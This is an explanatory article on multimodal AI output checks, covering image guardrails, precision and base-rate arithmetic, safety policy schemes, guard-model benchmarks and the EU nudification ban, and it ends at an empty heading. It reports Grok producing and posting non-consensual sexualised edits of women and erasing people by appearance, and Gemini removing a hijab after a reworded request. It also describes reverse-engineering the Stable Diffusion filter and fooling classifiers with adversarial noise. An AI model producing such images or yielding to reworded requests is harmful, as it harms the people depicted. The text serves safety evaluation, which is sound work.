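# Checking what multimodal AI produces: harmful-content guardrails and factuality measurement for images, audio and video

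## Two ways an output can be wrong, and the numbers that describe a check

Generative AI systems produce images, speech, music and video from written requests, and many also answer questions about pictures and recordings that a user supplies. The companies that run these systems check the output, mostly for content they have decided not to allow, such as sexual images of real people. Software does this checking just before the user sees a result. Researchers also measure how often the output is false, such as when a diagram has the wrong labels or a description mentions a dog that is not in the photograph.

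The checking has to be automatic because people generate too many images for human reviewers to look at them all. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that by 4 November 2026 people were creating 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's models alone, or about 6,600 a second. The figure covers ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the interface (API) through which other companies' software calls the models. Two months earlier, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) had reported more than 3 billion.

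### How the systems make images, audio and video

Many image generators use diffusion. In training, the developer adds random noise to real images and trains a neural network to remove it. To make a new image, the system starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, getting a little closer to a clean image each time. A text encoder turns the written request into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which guide every step. These steps usually operate on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

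*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five image generators whose parameters anyone can download, and they took between 9 and 20 steps to produce a picture. In a sample from the nine-step model, an estimate of the finished picture already showed a recognisable scene by the third or fourth step, so an image can be checked before it is complete.

The other common method is autoregressive generation, in which the model builds its output piece by piece and predicts each piece from those before it, as a language model does with text. In an addendum to GPT-4o's safety documentation, OpenAI (2025) contrasted its older image generator DALL·E, a diffusion model, with GPT-4o's image generation, which is autoregressive and built into the chat model. People call such a model natively multimodal, meaning that one network handles both words and pictures. It can use the chat model's knowledge,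 and in some newer versions the system searches the web before generating an image. Audio and video generators use the same two methods, but their sounds and frames also have to fit together over time.

### Harm and falsehood

A company's written policy lists what its system may not produce, and an output that breaks the policy is violative. This is separate from whether the output is false, so an output can be violative, false, both or neither.

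A deepfake, a fabricated picture or recording of a real person, is usually both harmful and false. According to the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), xAI's chatbot Grok generated and publicly shared around 3 million sexualised images of people without their consent between 29 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, about 23,000 of them likely depicting minors. Labelling the images "made with AI" would have corrected the falsehood but left most of the harm.

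An infographic can be harmful because it is accurate. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with its April 2026 image model, describes a test in which staff wrote prompts meant to produce images that would help a novice make dangerous substances such as biotoxins. A bioweapons expert examined the results and judged that a limited number were accurate enough to be of possible use. OpenAI responded with a biological-risk policy written specially for images. Those infographics would have scored well on a test that measured only accuracy.

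Suppose a student asks for a diagram of the heart and gets one with the aorta and the pulmonary artery swapped. The picture is false, but no ordinary content policy forbids it. "Harmless" here means only that the picture breaks no rule. The student may still fail an exam because of it, and the same mistake would matter more in a leaflet for patients. A correct diagram is neither harmful nor false, and most requests are presumably of this kind.

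A check for harm compares the output with a policy, while a check for falsehood compares it either with the picture, recording or document it is about (faithfulness) or with the world (factuality).

### Guardrails, safety training and provenance marks

A developer can try to prevent violative output by changing the generator. One way is to filter the training data. OpenAI uses safety classifiers on its training data to reduce explicit and other harmful material, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. Another way is to train the finished model further so that it no longer produces a given concept. Wang and colleagues list several such methods and note two drawbacks. Updating the model takes resources, and it does some damage to harmless concepts close to the forbidden one.

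OpenAI's Images 2.0 model, tested on prompts OpenAI designed to draw out policy-violating images, produced them 22.0% of the time in instant mode and 6.7% of the time in thinking mode, before any blocking. OpenAI credits the lower rate to training that teaches the thinking model to turn a bad request into an acceptable picture. But thinking mode also adds reasoning and tools, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

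A guardrail is a check outside the generator's own training that can block a request or an output. In the usual design, one classifier checks the prompt before generation and another checks the finished image, though deployed systems have more layers. The company can tighten a guardrail without retraining the generator. However, the usual guardrail can only refuse, and when it rejects a finished image, the computation used to make that image is wasted. InGuard is designed to address both drawbacks. It reads the generator's internal representations, alters the embeddings of risky prompts so that the generator may produce a safe image, and stops generation midway if the emerging image looks unsafe. It still counts as a guardrail because it doesn't change the generator's parameters.

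Provenance marks serve a different purpose, although companies often describe them in the same documents. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard for Content Credentials, which are cryptographically signed records attached to a file. According to *Forensic Tools for Content Provenance*, from the US Office of Research Integrity, a credential can show who made or changed the file, when, with what software, and what they changed. It can also identify the region of an image that AI modified and record the prompts used, according to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026). SynthID, from Google DeepMind, is an invisible watermark in the pixels or the sound.

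Metadata and watermarks complement each other. A screenshot or a change of file format can destroy the metadata, while a watermark is more likely to survive but carries less information, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). If OpenAI's public verification tool finds neither, the result is inconclusive, because someone may have removed them. Neither shows whether a picture is acceptable, since a sexual deepfake can carry valid credentials.

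### Recall, precision and the rest

A classifier usually computes a score, and someone picks a threshold; content scoring above it is flagged. OpenAI's free moderation model, for example, returns both a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

- **Recall** is the share of violative outputs that the check catches.
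- **The false positive rate** is the share of acceptable outputs that the check wrongly flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged outputs that are in fact violative.
- **The base rate** is how common violative outputs are in the traffic.

With the classifier and its threshold fixed, and the same kinds of images in each class, recall and the false positive rate do not depend on the base rate. Precision does. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a paper on detecting fraudulent websites, gives the relation, with R for recall, F for the false positive rate and r for the base rate:

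precision = (R × r) / (R × r + F × (1 − r))

The numerator is the share of all traffic that is violative and caught. The denominator adds the false alarms. When r is small, there are so many acceptable outputs that even a tiny F produces more false alarms than there are violations.

OpenAI's volume of 4 billion images a week illustrates how strong the effect is. Suppose that 1 image in 10,000 is violative, and that the check has a false positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 96%. The first two figures are assumptions. The recall is close to the 96.1% measured for Images 2.0 in instant mode, where the prompt and image checks together caught 658 of 685 violative images, though that test used prompts written to cause trouble rather than ordinary traffic.

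There are then 400,000 violative images in a week. The check catches 384,000 and misses 16,000. It also blocks 0.1% of the 3,999.6 million acceptable images, or about 4 million. Precision is 384,000 divided by roughly 4.38 million, or about 9%. So a check that wrongly blocks only one in a thousand acceptable images is still wrong about ten of every eleven images it blocks.

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The table keeps the same traffic and adds two more threshold settings, with invented but plausible rates.

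| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Violative images let through | Acceptable images blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.01% | 80,000 | 400,000 | 44% |
| As in the example | 96% | 0.1% | 16,000 | 4 million | 9% |
| Strict | 99% | 1% | 4,000 | 40 million | 1% |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one blocks about 56 more acceptable images for every extra violating image caught, compared with about 3,000 when moving from the middle setting to the strict one.

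No formula determines the right row. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness and safety called the Columbia Convening, recommends adjusting the threshold to balance over-filtering against safety. It also warns that classifiers often over-trigger on content related to marginalised groups, so an average false positive rate can hide an unfairly high rate for those groups. The choice also depends heavily on what happens after a flag. A precision of 9% may be tolerable if the user only has to ask again, but it would be indefensible as grounds for closing accounts. Even with its existing review process, Snap, the company behind Snapchat, reversed its decision in 31,951 of 471,892 appeals against locked accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

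The guess of 1 in 10,000 matches Snap's estimate that about 0.01% of views on its platform in that half-year were of content that broke its rules. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity was 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and that of violent and graphic content was 0.20–0.21%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The comparison is loose because people on social platforms mostly share things they did not generate.

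An image generator with weak restrictions can have a much higher base rate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of Grok's images and, with the help of AI analysis, classed 65% as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Not every sexualised image breaks every policy, but a base rate near 65% would raise the example's precision above 99%. The check would still let through 4% of a very large number of violating images. The base rate depends partly on what the generator's restrictions allow and on who has heard about it.

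Meta puts the precision of its enforcement at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Reaching 91% in the worked example without losing recall would require cutting the false positive rate from one acceptable image in a thousand to about one in 100,000. The assumed rate of 0.1% may also be too low. The conventional guardrail that Wang and colleagues built for comparison blocked 9.3–10.6% of benign requests, though their test set includes harmless prompts written to fall close to a forbidden category, where mistakes are most likely.

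Published precision figures need care for the same reason. The check in the example would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set that is half violative. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish text classifier, cites a precision of 11.4% for one widely used guard model on real traffic, where a few per cent of the input was harmful. It notes that broad detectors of this kind do well on test sets with a high proportion of harmful examples. The ranking of systems can change too. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, an ensemble of detectors had 9.4 times the false positive rate of a single rival. If 1% of images are synthetic, the ensemble's precision is 13% and the rival's is 57%.

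When a harm is rarer, a check needs a proportionally lower false positive rate to keep the same precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a hypothetical defence against deepfake fraud that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of honest interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, precision is 47.6%. If 0.1% are attacks, precision drops to 8.3%, and wrongful interruptions must fall tenfold to bring it back to about 47%. The paper recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates because nobody knows the true rate exactly.

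Low false positive rates are also hard to establish. If a check flags none of 1,000 acceptable images in a test, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. At 4 billion images a week, that rate would mean about 12 million wrongful blocks. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-moderation service, therefore computes precision from the pessimistic ends of its error margins, at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. With the raw results, any detector that made no false alarms in the test would appear to have perfect precision at every base rate.

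## What counts as an undesirable image

To compute recall or precision, someone must first sort a set of images into violative and acceptable ones. Developers or researchers start with a policy in ordinary language, divide it into categories, collect images that might fall under each, and have people or models label them. Two tests of the same generator can therefore disagree simply because they use different categories.

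*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's content policy for its DALL·E generator. Its roughly 10,000 images come from a public collection of web pictures and a site for AI-generated ones, and the researchers labelled the images themselves. *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) draws on regulations and several providers' rules, and sorts the risks into toxicity, privacy and fairness. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) compares the policies of seven platforms and companies. OpenAI's free moderation model has its own scheme, which covers text as well as images.

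| Scheme | Categories | What it includes besides sex and violence |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, UnsafeBench | 11 | Hate, harassment, self-harm, shocking images, illegal activity, deception, politics, health, spam |
| Li and colleagues, T2ISafety | 44, grouped into 12 tasks | Hate, humiliation, public figures, identity documents, intellectual property, balance of gender, age and race |
| Zhang and colleagues, T2I-RiskyPrompt | 14, grouped into 6 | Disturbing content, illegal activity, copyright, political figures and metaphors |
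| OpenAI, omni-moderation | 13, of which 6 apply to images | Self-harm only, where images are concerned |

Zhang and colleagues count a generated picture of Elsa, the heroine of Disney's *Frozen*, as copyright infringement. Li and colleagues would probably classify it under privacy, where they put intellectual property. It fits none of the 11 UnsafeBench categories and none of the moderation model's categories. Zhang and colleagues go beyond offensive content because copyright violations expose companies to legal liability and political images provoke public controversy. Both are risks to the company, but they may not harm viewers.

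Fairness is different because Li and colleagues define it for a set of images, not a single one. They ask a generator for many pictures of people, count how often each group appears, and compare the proportions with an even split. Their score is 1 − H/log n, where n is the number of groups and H is the entropy of the observed proportions, a measure of how evenly they are spread. An even split scores 0, and a set showing only one group scores 1. If 90 of 100 pictures of doctors show men and 10 show women, the score is about 0.53, though each picture may be acceptable on its own. An output classifier cannot detect this imbalance because it looks at one image at a time.

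The moderation model has the opposite limitation. OpenAI's June 2026 document marks seven of the model's categories as text only: harassment, hate and illicit advice, each with a more severe variant, and sexual content involving minors. (CSAM needs separate detection methods anyway.) The other six, which also apply to images, cover sexual content, violence and self-harm. The model could therefore fail to flag a picture of a Nazi rally that shows no violence, and the missing flag would not mean that it had checked the picture for hate.

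### Context inside and outside the picture

A classifier can judge some images almost entirely from their pixels. A photograph of a mutilated body, for example, breaks most policies wherever it appears. Other images are acceptable in one setting and not in another, so even a good classifier cannot judge them from the pixels alone.

Whether nudity counts as undesirable depends on the policy and the context. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical policy that permits exposed bodies in medical or educational images, and a family policy that blocks them everywhere. An image check can often get part of the context from the picture, for example by recognising an operating theatre or an anatomical diagram. But someone who wants a sexual image can ask for one in the style of a medical textbook, and then the check has to judge whether the setting is a pretext.

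Whether a hate symbol is undesirable depends even more on how it is used. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models under five policies generated with Google's Gemini model. One of these, printed in the paper's supplement, allows a historical Nazi flag in a museum exhibit and a swastika in a Hindu, Buddhist or Jain setting, but forbids an SS emblem as a profile picture. An image can show a museum's glass case, but not that the image is being used as a profile picture. The same policy allows footage of surgery for teaching and forbids gore posted "without context", which is a fact about the post. A social platform can check the post, but an image generator makes the picture before any post exists, so the only information about where it will be used is what the user says, if the user says anything.

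Image checks may miss offensive words that are plainly visible in a picture. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues had four generators draw pictures containing insults, slurs and sexual terms. Two filters built for visual scenes caught between 6% and 46% of the results, depending on the filter and the generator. Software that read the lettering and passed it to a toxicity filter caught 50% to 91%. The same toxicity filter had flagged every one of these words as plain text in the prompt, so the misses came from how the words were drawn and read. The software misses slightly misspelt slurs that a person still recognises.

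Better character recognition would fix much of that, but it would not help with a word like "penetrating", which is ordinary in an image about computer security and can be obscene beside a different picture. Kumar and colleagues found that none of the toxicity filters they tried flagged such words. To judge them, a filter has to consider the text and the scene together, both of which are in the image.

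### An edited photo of someone who did not agree

A realistic picture of a woman in a bikini could be a holiday photo, a picture of a woman who does not exist, an edit a professional model requested of her own photo, or an edit a stranger made to humiliate the woman shown, and a checker could receive identical pixels in all four cases.

Access to the input image narrows this down. If the uploaded photo shows the same woman in a winter coat, the system has undressed her. The request shows whether the user asked for that, since generators also make changes nobody asked for. Even with both, the system cannot determine whether the woman consented, because no file it handles contains that information. The user can claim to be the woman in the photo, but the system would usually have no way to check.

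A company can avoid the problem by writing a broader rule, for instance that its system never makes a clothed person in an uploaded photo less clothed. The check then needs only the input and the output. But the system will also refuse people who want to edit their own pictures this way, and some innocent work, such as a shop trying swimwear on a consenting model. For a general-purpose chatbot that seems acceptable, since being undressed without consent is much worse than being refused an edit.

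Some harmful edits leave nothing suspicious in the output. Rizwan (2026) reported in *Grok's 'Terrorist' Test* that xAI's Grok, when told to "remove the terrorist" from a picture, erased people based on their clothing and looks. One test image showed two differently dressed women, each carrying a child and a gun. The edited picture simply has one person fewer, so the prejudice is visible only to someone who has both the request and the original.

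Grok's sexualised edits drew public attention to the issue of consent. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X replied to women's photos by telling Grok to undress the women, and Grok posted the results publicly. One user told it to take the hijabs off three women and dress them in "revealing outfits". According to RSN's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs*, Grok replied with an image of the three in partly see-through dresses, which received more than 700,000 views.

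The OECD's figure of 3 million sexualised images is extrapolated from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample of 20,000. If the 65% of the sample that was sexualised corresponds to 3 million images, Grok made about 4.6 million in total. On the same scaling, the 23,000 images that appeared to show minors correspond to about 100 in the sample. Chance alone could move the 23,000 estimate by a fifth in either direction, and the AI classifier's mistakes about age could move it further. The description "non-consensual" is less well supported than the counts, because a sample of finished images can show how many are sexualised but not how many of the people in them had agreed. Given what users were openly asking for, it is reasonable to think that very many had not.

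French authorities investigated X, and Malaysia temporarily restricted Grok. xAI later announced that its image generator would refuse to undress "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026). This is a broad rule of the kind described above because it does not depend on consent.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

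EU lawmakers made consent the test for sexual or intimate images of identifiable people, but avoided requiring anyone to verify it for each image. The ban is an amendment to the EU's AI Act and has applied since 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes its wording. It covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent to that particular generation or edit. A separate clause covers systems that generate CSAM.

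A provider breaks the rule if its system is intended to produce such output, or if the output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that comes to light. The second condition covers general-purpose generators such as Grok. Both conditions concern what the system does, so a regulator can find a violation without knowing who consented to which picture. A business or other deployer is liable only if it uses the system to make such material.

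Where consent is at issue, making a photo public does not count as agreeing to a sexual version of it, and labeling the result fictional does not supply the missing consent, as Yokota (2026) explains in *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?*. The ban also excludes edits that neither expose more of someone's intimate parts nor change the nature of a sexual act. Applying that exclusion requires comparing the output with the original.

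The law's wording leaves it unclear whether a bikini edit, the typical Grok image, counts as showing "intimate parts". The law also requires reliable prevention but doesn't specify what recall is sufficient. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* invites comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies. The Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps out of their stores, search results and platforms.

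### A hijab as a test of where policies differ

The ban would not cover an edit that only removes a woman's hijab, since hair is not ordinarily considered an intimate part, but for many women who wear one, the exposure is a serious violation. Bot Mutiny describes how chatbots responded when The Guardian gave them an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the hijab. The newspaper ran the test, published on 1 October 2026, after a French member of parliament posted a photo of a Muslim woman that had been altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress.

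ChatGPT and Grok did so. Gemini first refused, saying it could not alter a real person's appearance without consent, but produced a bareheaded version when the Guardian asked for a more "western" look. Claude, which cannot edit images, said it would refuse such an edit of a real woman. ChatGPT and Grok declined to remove a woman's dress, although Grok offered underwear as a milder alternative. ChatGPT also removed a Sikh turban and a nun's habit on request. Gemini removed the habit immediately but removed the turban only after the "western" prompt.

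ChatGPT gave the reason that removing a dress exposes the body and removing a hijab does not. It later acknowledged that exposing a woman's hair can violate her privacy or religious practice. These explanations are weak evidence of the companies' written rules, because a chatbot can produce a plausible reason after the fact. All four companies declined to comment. The test picture did not show a real person, so a rule about real people's consent did not strictly apply. The test does show that ChatGPT and Grok treated nudity as the boundary, and that Gemini's stricter answer changed when the request was reworded.

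Removal can also happen without malice. In a letter in Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a Berkeley researcher reports uploading photos of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot tools. Twenty-two replaced the hijab with invented hair, apparently as a side effect of making a portrait. No classifier trained on ordinary categories would flag the result, which is a professional-looking picture of a woman with her hair showing.

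### Whose judgement the labels record

People disagree about whether a bareheaded portrait is harmful, and benchmark labels usually come from only a few people. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that ideas of what is unsafe vary with cultural background, so they adopted a company's policy. Three team members labelled each image. Labelling within the team spared outsiders from seeing distressing pictures but narrowed the range of people judging. Li and colleagues used ten annotators. Two looked at each image, a third joined if they disagreed, and the majority decided.

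A majority vote is a sensible way to remove careless mistakes, but it handles real differences between communities badly. Suppose that 10% of one community and 90% of another would call a picture unsafe. The majority vote of three raters would be "safe" 97% of the time if they came from the first community, and "unsafe" 97% of the time if they came from the second. Either panel would look consistent, but the published label would depend on which community the researchers recruited from. With mixed panels, the label would vary from draw to draw, and the disagreement would look like noise.

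Writing the policy down reduces the disagreement but doesn't eliminate it. Song and colleagues gave participants an image and explicit rules, and the participants' answers matched the benchmark's labels 88% of the time on one half of the test and 90% on the other. The mismatches could be human mistakes or faulty labels. A separate audit found that about 5% of the benchmark's items were below standard, so faulty labels probably account for some of the mismatches.

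### Guard models that read the policy

When rules differ between companies and change with the law, a guard model that can apply any policy given to it as text would help. Many guard models accept a policy this way, and Piao and colleagues tested whether they follow it. They took unsafe images from an existing test set and used an AI editor to make a nearly identical safe version of each, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled 62 of these pairs under each of the five policies. The share of images labelled unsafe ranged from zero under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which forbids even a picture of a kiss.

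The score for each policy is F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), except for the permissive policy, where the score is accuracy because no images are unsafe. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model with no guard training, averaged 48.7 over the five policies. QwenGuard-7B, which its developers had trained on a single policy, averaged 32.8. It flagged a revolver in a museum display even though the policy it was given allowed historical exhibits. Piao and colleagues' best guard, trained by rewarding correct verdicts under stated policies, reached 49.4, which is no real improvement over Qwen2.5-VL-7B on so few images.

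Even these averages overstate how well the models do. A model that calls every image safe would score 100 under the permissive policy and 0 under the rest, for an average of 20, and Meta's Llama Guard averaged only 22.7. Under the strictest policy, a model that calls every image unsafe would score about 74, higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B (70.3) and Piao and colleagues' best guard (66.2).

Song and colleagues designed a measure on which such tricks fail. Their benchmark has 2,000 questions about 265 images, under 28 policies for settings such as journalism, gaming and medical education. They pair questions about the same image under two policies, one that allows it and one that blocks it. A model earns credit only if it gets both right, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. Tossing a coin for each question would score about 25% if only the verdict counted.

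| Model | F1 | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard model | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Piao and colleagues' guard, trained without edited pairs | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, Song and colleagues' guard | 76.9 | 72.1 |

The two older guard models did far worse than chance because their verdicts depended on the image, regardless of the policy. The general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google, both since superseded, changed their answers correctly about half the time. PolicyShiftGuard did best because Song and colleagues trained it on matched pairs. They penalised it unless it rated an image as more unsafe under the blocking policy than under the permissive one. Without that penalty, the 7B model's F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2.

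Its lead should be discounted somewhat because the same team built the model and the test, and half of the test uses the kind of policy the model was trained on. On the other half, which uses unfamiliar policies, the model still had the better paired score, 70.4 against Gemini's 55.9, but Gemini gave more correct answers overall, 78.3% against 69.9%. An operator who writes an unusual rule should expect either model to get many images wrong.

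### One standard or many

The argument for a single fixed standard is that it makes violation rates from different companies comparable. In Piao and colleagues' study, the share of images judged unsafe fell from 59% to zero when only the policy changed, so a company could improve its published rate by relaxing its rules. A fixed standard also suits existing guard models, most of which apply one set of rules much better than they switch between several.

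However, a surgical training site and a children's drawing app cannot sensibly share a rule on nudity. Someone would also have to write a worldwide standard, and in practice it has often come from a few American companies' terms of use. The hijab test suggests what such a standard would miss.

The two demands conflict less than they seem to, because a company can enforce its own rules in its product and still publish test results under a common policy. The law sets a minimum for both. Song and colleagues' labelling method makes this easier. Three AI models recorded about 53 facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting, and fixed rules then turned those facts into a verdict for each policy. When a policy changes, someone can rewrite the rule and recompute the labels without looking at the images again. This works only for facts that an annotator can see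 in the image, so a benchmark built this way could test a rule against nudity but not a rule about consent.

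## How a classifier decides that an image is unsafe

A policy and a set of labels fix the right verdict on an image. A detector has to reach that verdict from the pixels, often in well under a second. Most detectors start in the same way: a neural network that has already learned from a very large collection of pictures turns the image into a list of numbers describing its content. The detectors differ in how they get from those numbers to "unsafe", and in the pictures their developers used to teach them. (Hash matching, which looks for copies of known illegal images, is a separate technique and cannot judge a picture that nobody has catalogued.)

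### Similarity to a fixed list of concepts

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022, with a filter that blacked out explicit pictures. Nobody had documented how the filter worked. CompVis's *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* has "More information needed" in the fields for the developer, the training data and the test data. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the design from the published code.

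The filter relies on CLIP, a pair of networks from OpenAI, one for images and one for text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers, or vectors. The filter's developers ran 17 short texts, such as "nude", through the text network and stored the results. The filter then handles each new image in three steps:

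1. CLIP's image network turns the finished picture into a vector e of 768 numbers.
2. The filter computes the cosine similarity between e and each stored concept vector c.
3. If any similarity exceeds the threshold for that concept, the filter blocks the picture. The thresholds lie between 0.18 and 0.22.

The formula for the second step is

cos(e, c) = (e · c) / (‖e‖ × ‖c‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of their lengths, so the score depends only on their directions. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

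Suppose the vectors had three entries instead of 768, with e = (1, 2, 2) and c = (6, −3, 2). Their lengths are 3 and 7, and e · c = 6 − 6 + 4 = 4. The similarity is 4/21, or 0.1905. If the threshold for this concept is 0.20, the picture passes.

Three more stored vectors represent depictions of children. When a picture is close enough to one of them, the filter lowers its other thresholds by 0.01. The threshold in the example drops to 0.19, so the filter now blocks the same picture.

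The developers had published the concepts only as vectors, to spare users the explicit words. Rando and colleagues ran long word lists through CLIP until the outputs matched the vectors, and found that all 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex, so the filter did not check for violence or gore. It also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the prompt named Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz or simply "a man". CLIP placed pictures of Trump near the concept "nsfw" (not safe for work), and whoever sets the thresholds cannot know about such unintended associations in advance.

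The Stable Diffusion filter is now mostly of historical interest. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three checks with the verdicts two people had agreed on for 400 generated images. The filter matched those verdicts 59.0% of the time, compared with 89.2% for OpenAI's moderation model and the 50% expected from a coin toss.

### Classifiers trained on labelled images

A developer who has labelled pictures can let the computer find the dividing line. The simplest version keeps CLIP as it is and adds one layer, which computes

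score = σ(w · e + b)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until pictures labelled unsafe score high and the others score low. Nobody has to choose a word for the concept, but the classifier learns only the kinds of harm that its examples contain.

Several widely used classifiers are variations on this approach. MultiHeaded adds a separate output for each category on top of CLIP and was trained only on images from text-to-image models. Q16 keeps the comparison with text vectors but learns the two vectors, one for morally positive pictures and one for morally negative ones. NudeNet does not use CLIP; it is a smaller network trained from scratch on 160,000 labelled images.

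### UnsafeBench: the same classifiers on real and generated images

Most of these classifiers were trained on photographs, so their developers could not be sure they would work on generated pictures. Qu and colleagues built UnsafeBench largely to test this. They searched LAION-5B for web pictures and Lexica for generated ones, using 158 keywords for unsafe content, and collected 12,932 pictures. After they discarded those they could not judge, such as blurry ones, 10,146 remained, split almost evenly between real and generated. They labelled 4,048 of these unsafe.

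They tested five conventional classifiers: the three just described, the Stable Diffusion filter, and NSFW_Detector. They also tested three general vision-language models, LLaVA, InstructBLIP and OpenAI's GPT-4V. They gave each of these models every image with three differently worded prompts, used a small language model to sort the replies into safe and unsafe, and took the majority result. A refusal to answer counted as unsafe. They scored each classifier only on the categories it was meant to cover. The table gives F1 for the two categories where the shift from real to generated images is easiest to see.

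| Classifier | Sexual, real | Sexual, generated | Violence, real | Violence, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | 0.833 | 0.727 | – | – |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | – | – |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | – | – |
| Q16 | – | – | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.247 | 0.533 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.413 | 0.632 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.606 | 0.629 |
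| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.774 | 0.712 |

NudeNet and NSFW_Detector were trained on real photographs and did worse on generated images, while MultiHeaded was trained on generated images and did much better on them. This is consistent with classifiers working best on the kind of image they were trained on, but it can't be the whole explanation, because LLaVA also did better on generated images without being trained for this task.

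F1, like precision, normally rises with the share of unsafe images. That share is higher among the generated images (44%) than among the real ones (36%), so the mix probably doesn't explain the drops, although the shares within single categories may differ.

To find a cause, Qu and colleagues grouped the misclassified pictures by similarity. Painterly styles and grids of several small pictures stood out among the generated ones. The researchers then took real photographs that the classifiers had judged correctly and made versions of them in an oil-painting style or as a grid. The classifiers made more mistakes as the style got stronger or the grid got finer. Only 17 originals and 153 variations passed a check that the content had stayed the same, so the test supports the explanation but doesn't show how much of the drop it accounts for.

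Scores differed more between categories than between real and generated images. Average F1 was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images but below 0.5 for hate, harassment and self-harm. Q16 had the best F1 on hate, at 0.533. GPT-4V missed 14% of the hateful images but flagged 43% of the safe ones, whereas Q16 missed 31% and flagged 17%. There were 58 hateful images that both missed, including some that showed neo-Nazi tattoos and a well-known antisemitic cartoon.

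GPT-4V did best in most categories, but it took about 50 minutes and $20 to check 1,000 images. At that price, checking 4 billion images a week would cost $80 million a week. Its overall F1 ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 depending on the prompt's wording. Researchers have therefore often used a cheap combination of Q16 and NudeNet, which flags an image if either one does. Its F1 on UnsafeBench was 0.665.

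The researchers also added faint noise to images that the classifiers had judged correctly. Random noise had almost no effect, but noise computed from a classifier's own parameters to cause an error caused far more errors. Averaged over random noise and three kinds of computed noise, the conventional classifiers still judged only 29–51% of the images correctly, compared with 56–73% for LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Most of the classifiers were also easier to fool with generated images. Computing such noise requires access to the parameters, which anyone can download for a public filter but not for a company's private one.

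Qu and colleagues trained new classifiers on 80% of their labelled images. A fine-tuned LLaVA reached an F1 of 0.790 on generated images across six datasets, compared with 0.665 for GPT-4V. A single layer on top of CLIP, trained on the same images, reached 0.782. So on generated images, nearly all of the gain over GPT-4V came from the training examples. LLaVA did better than the CLIP classifier on datasets not used in training, at 0.840 against 0.771.

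### Guard models that answer a question about the image

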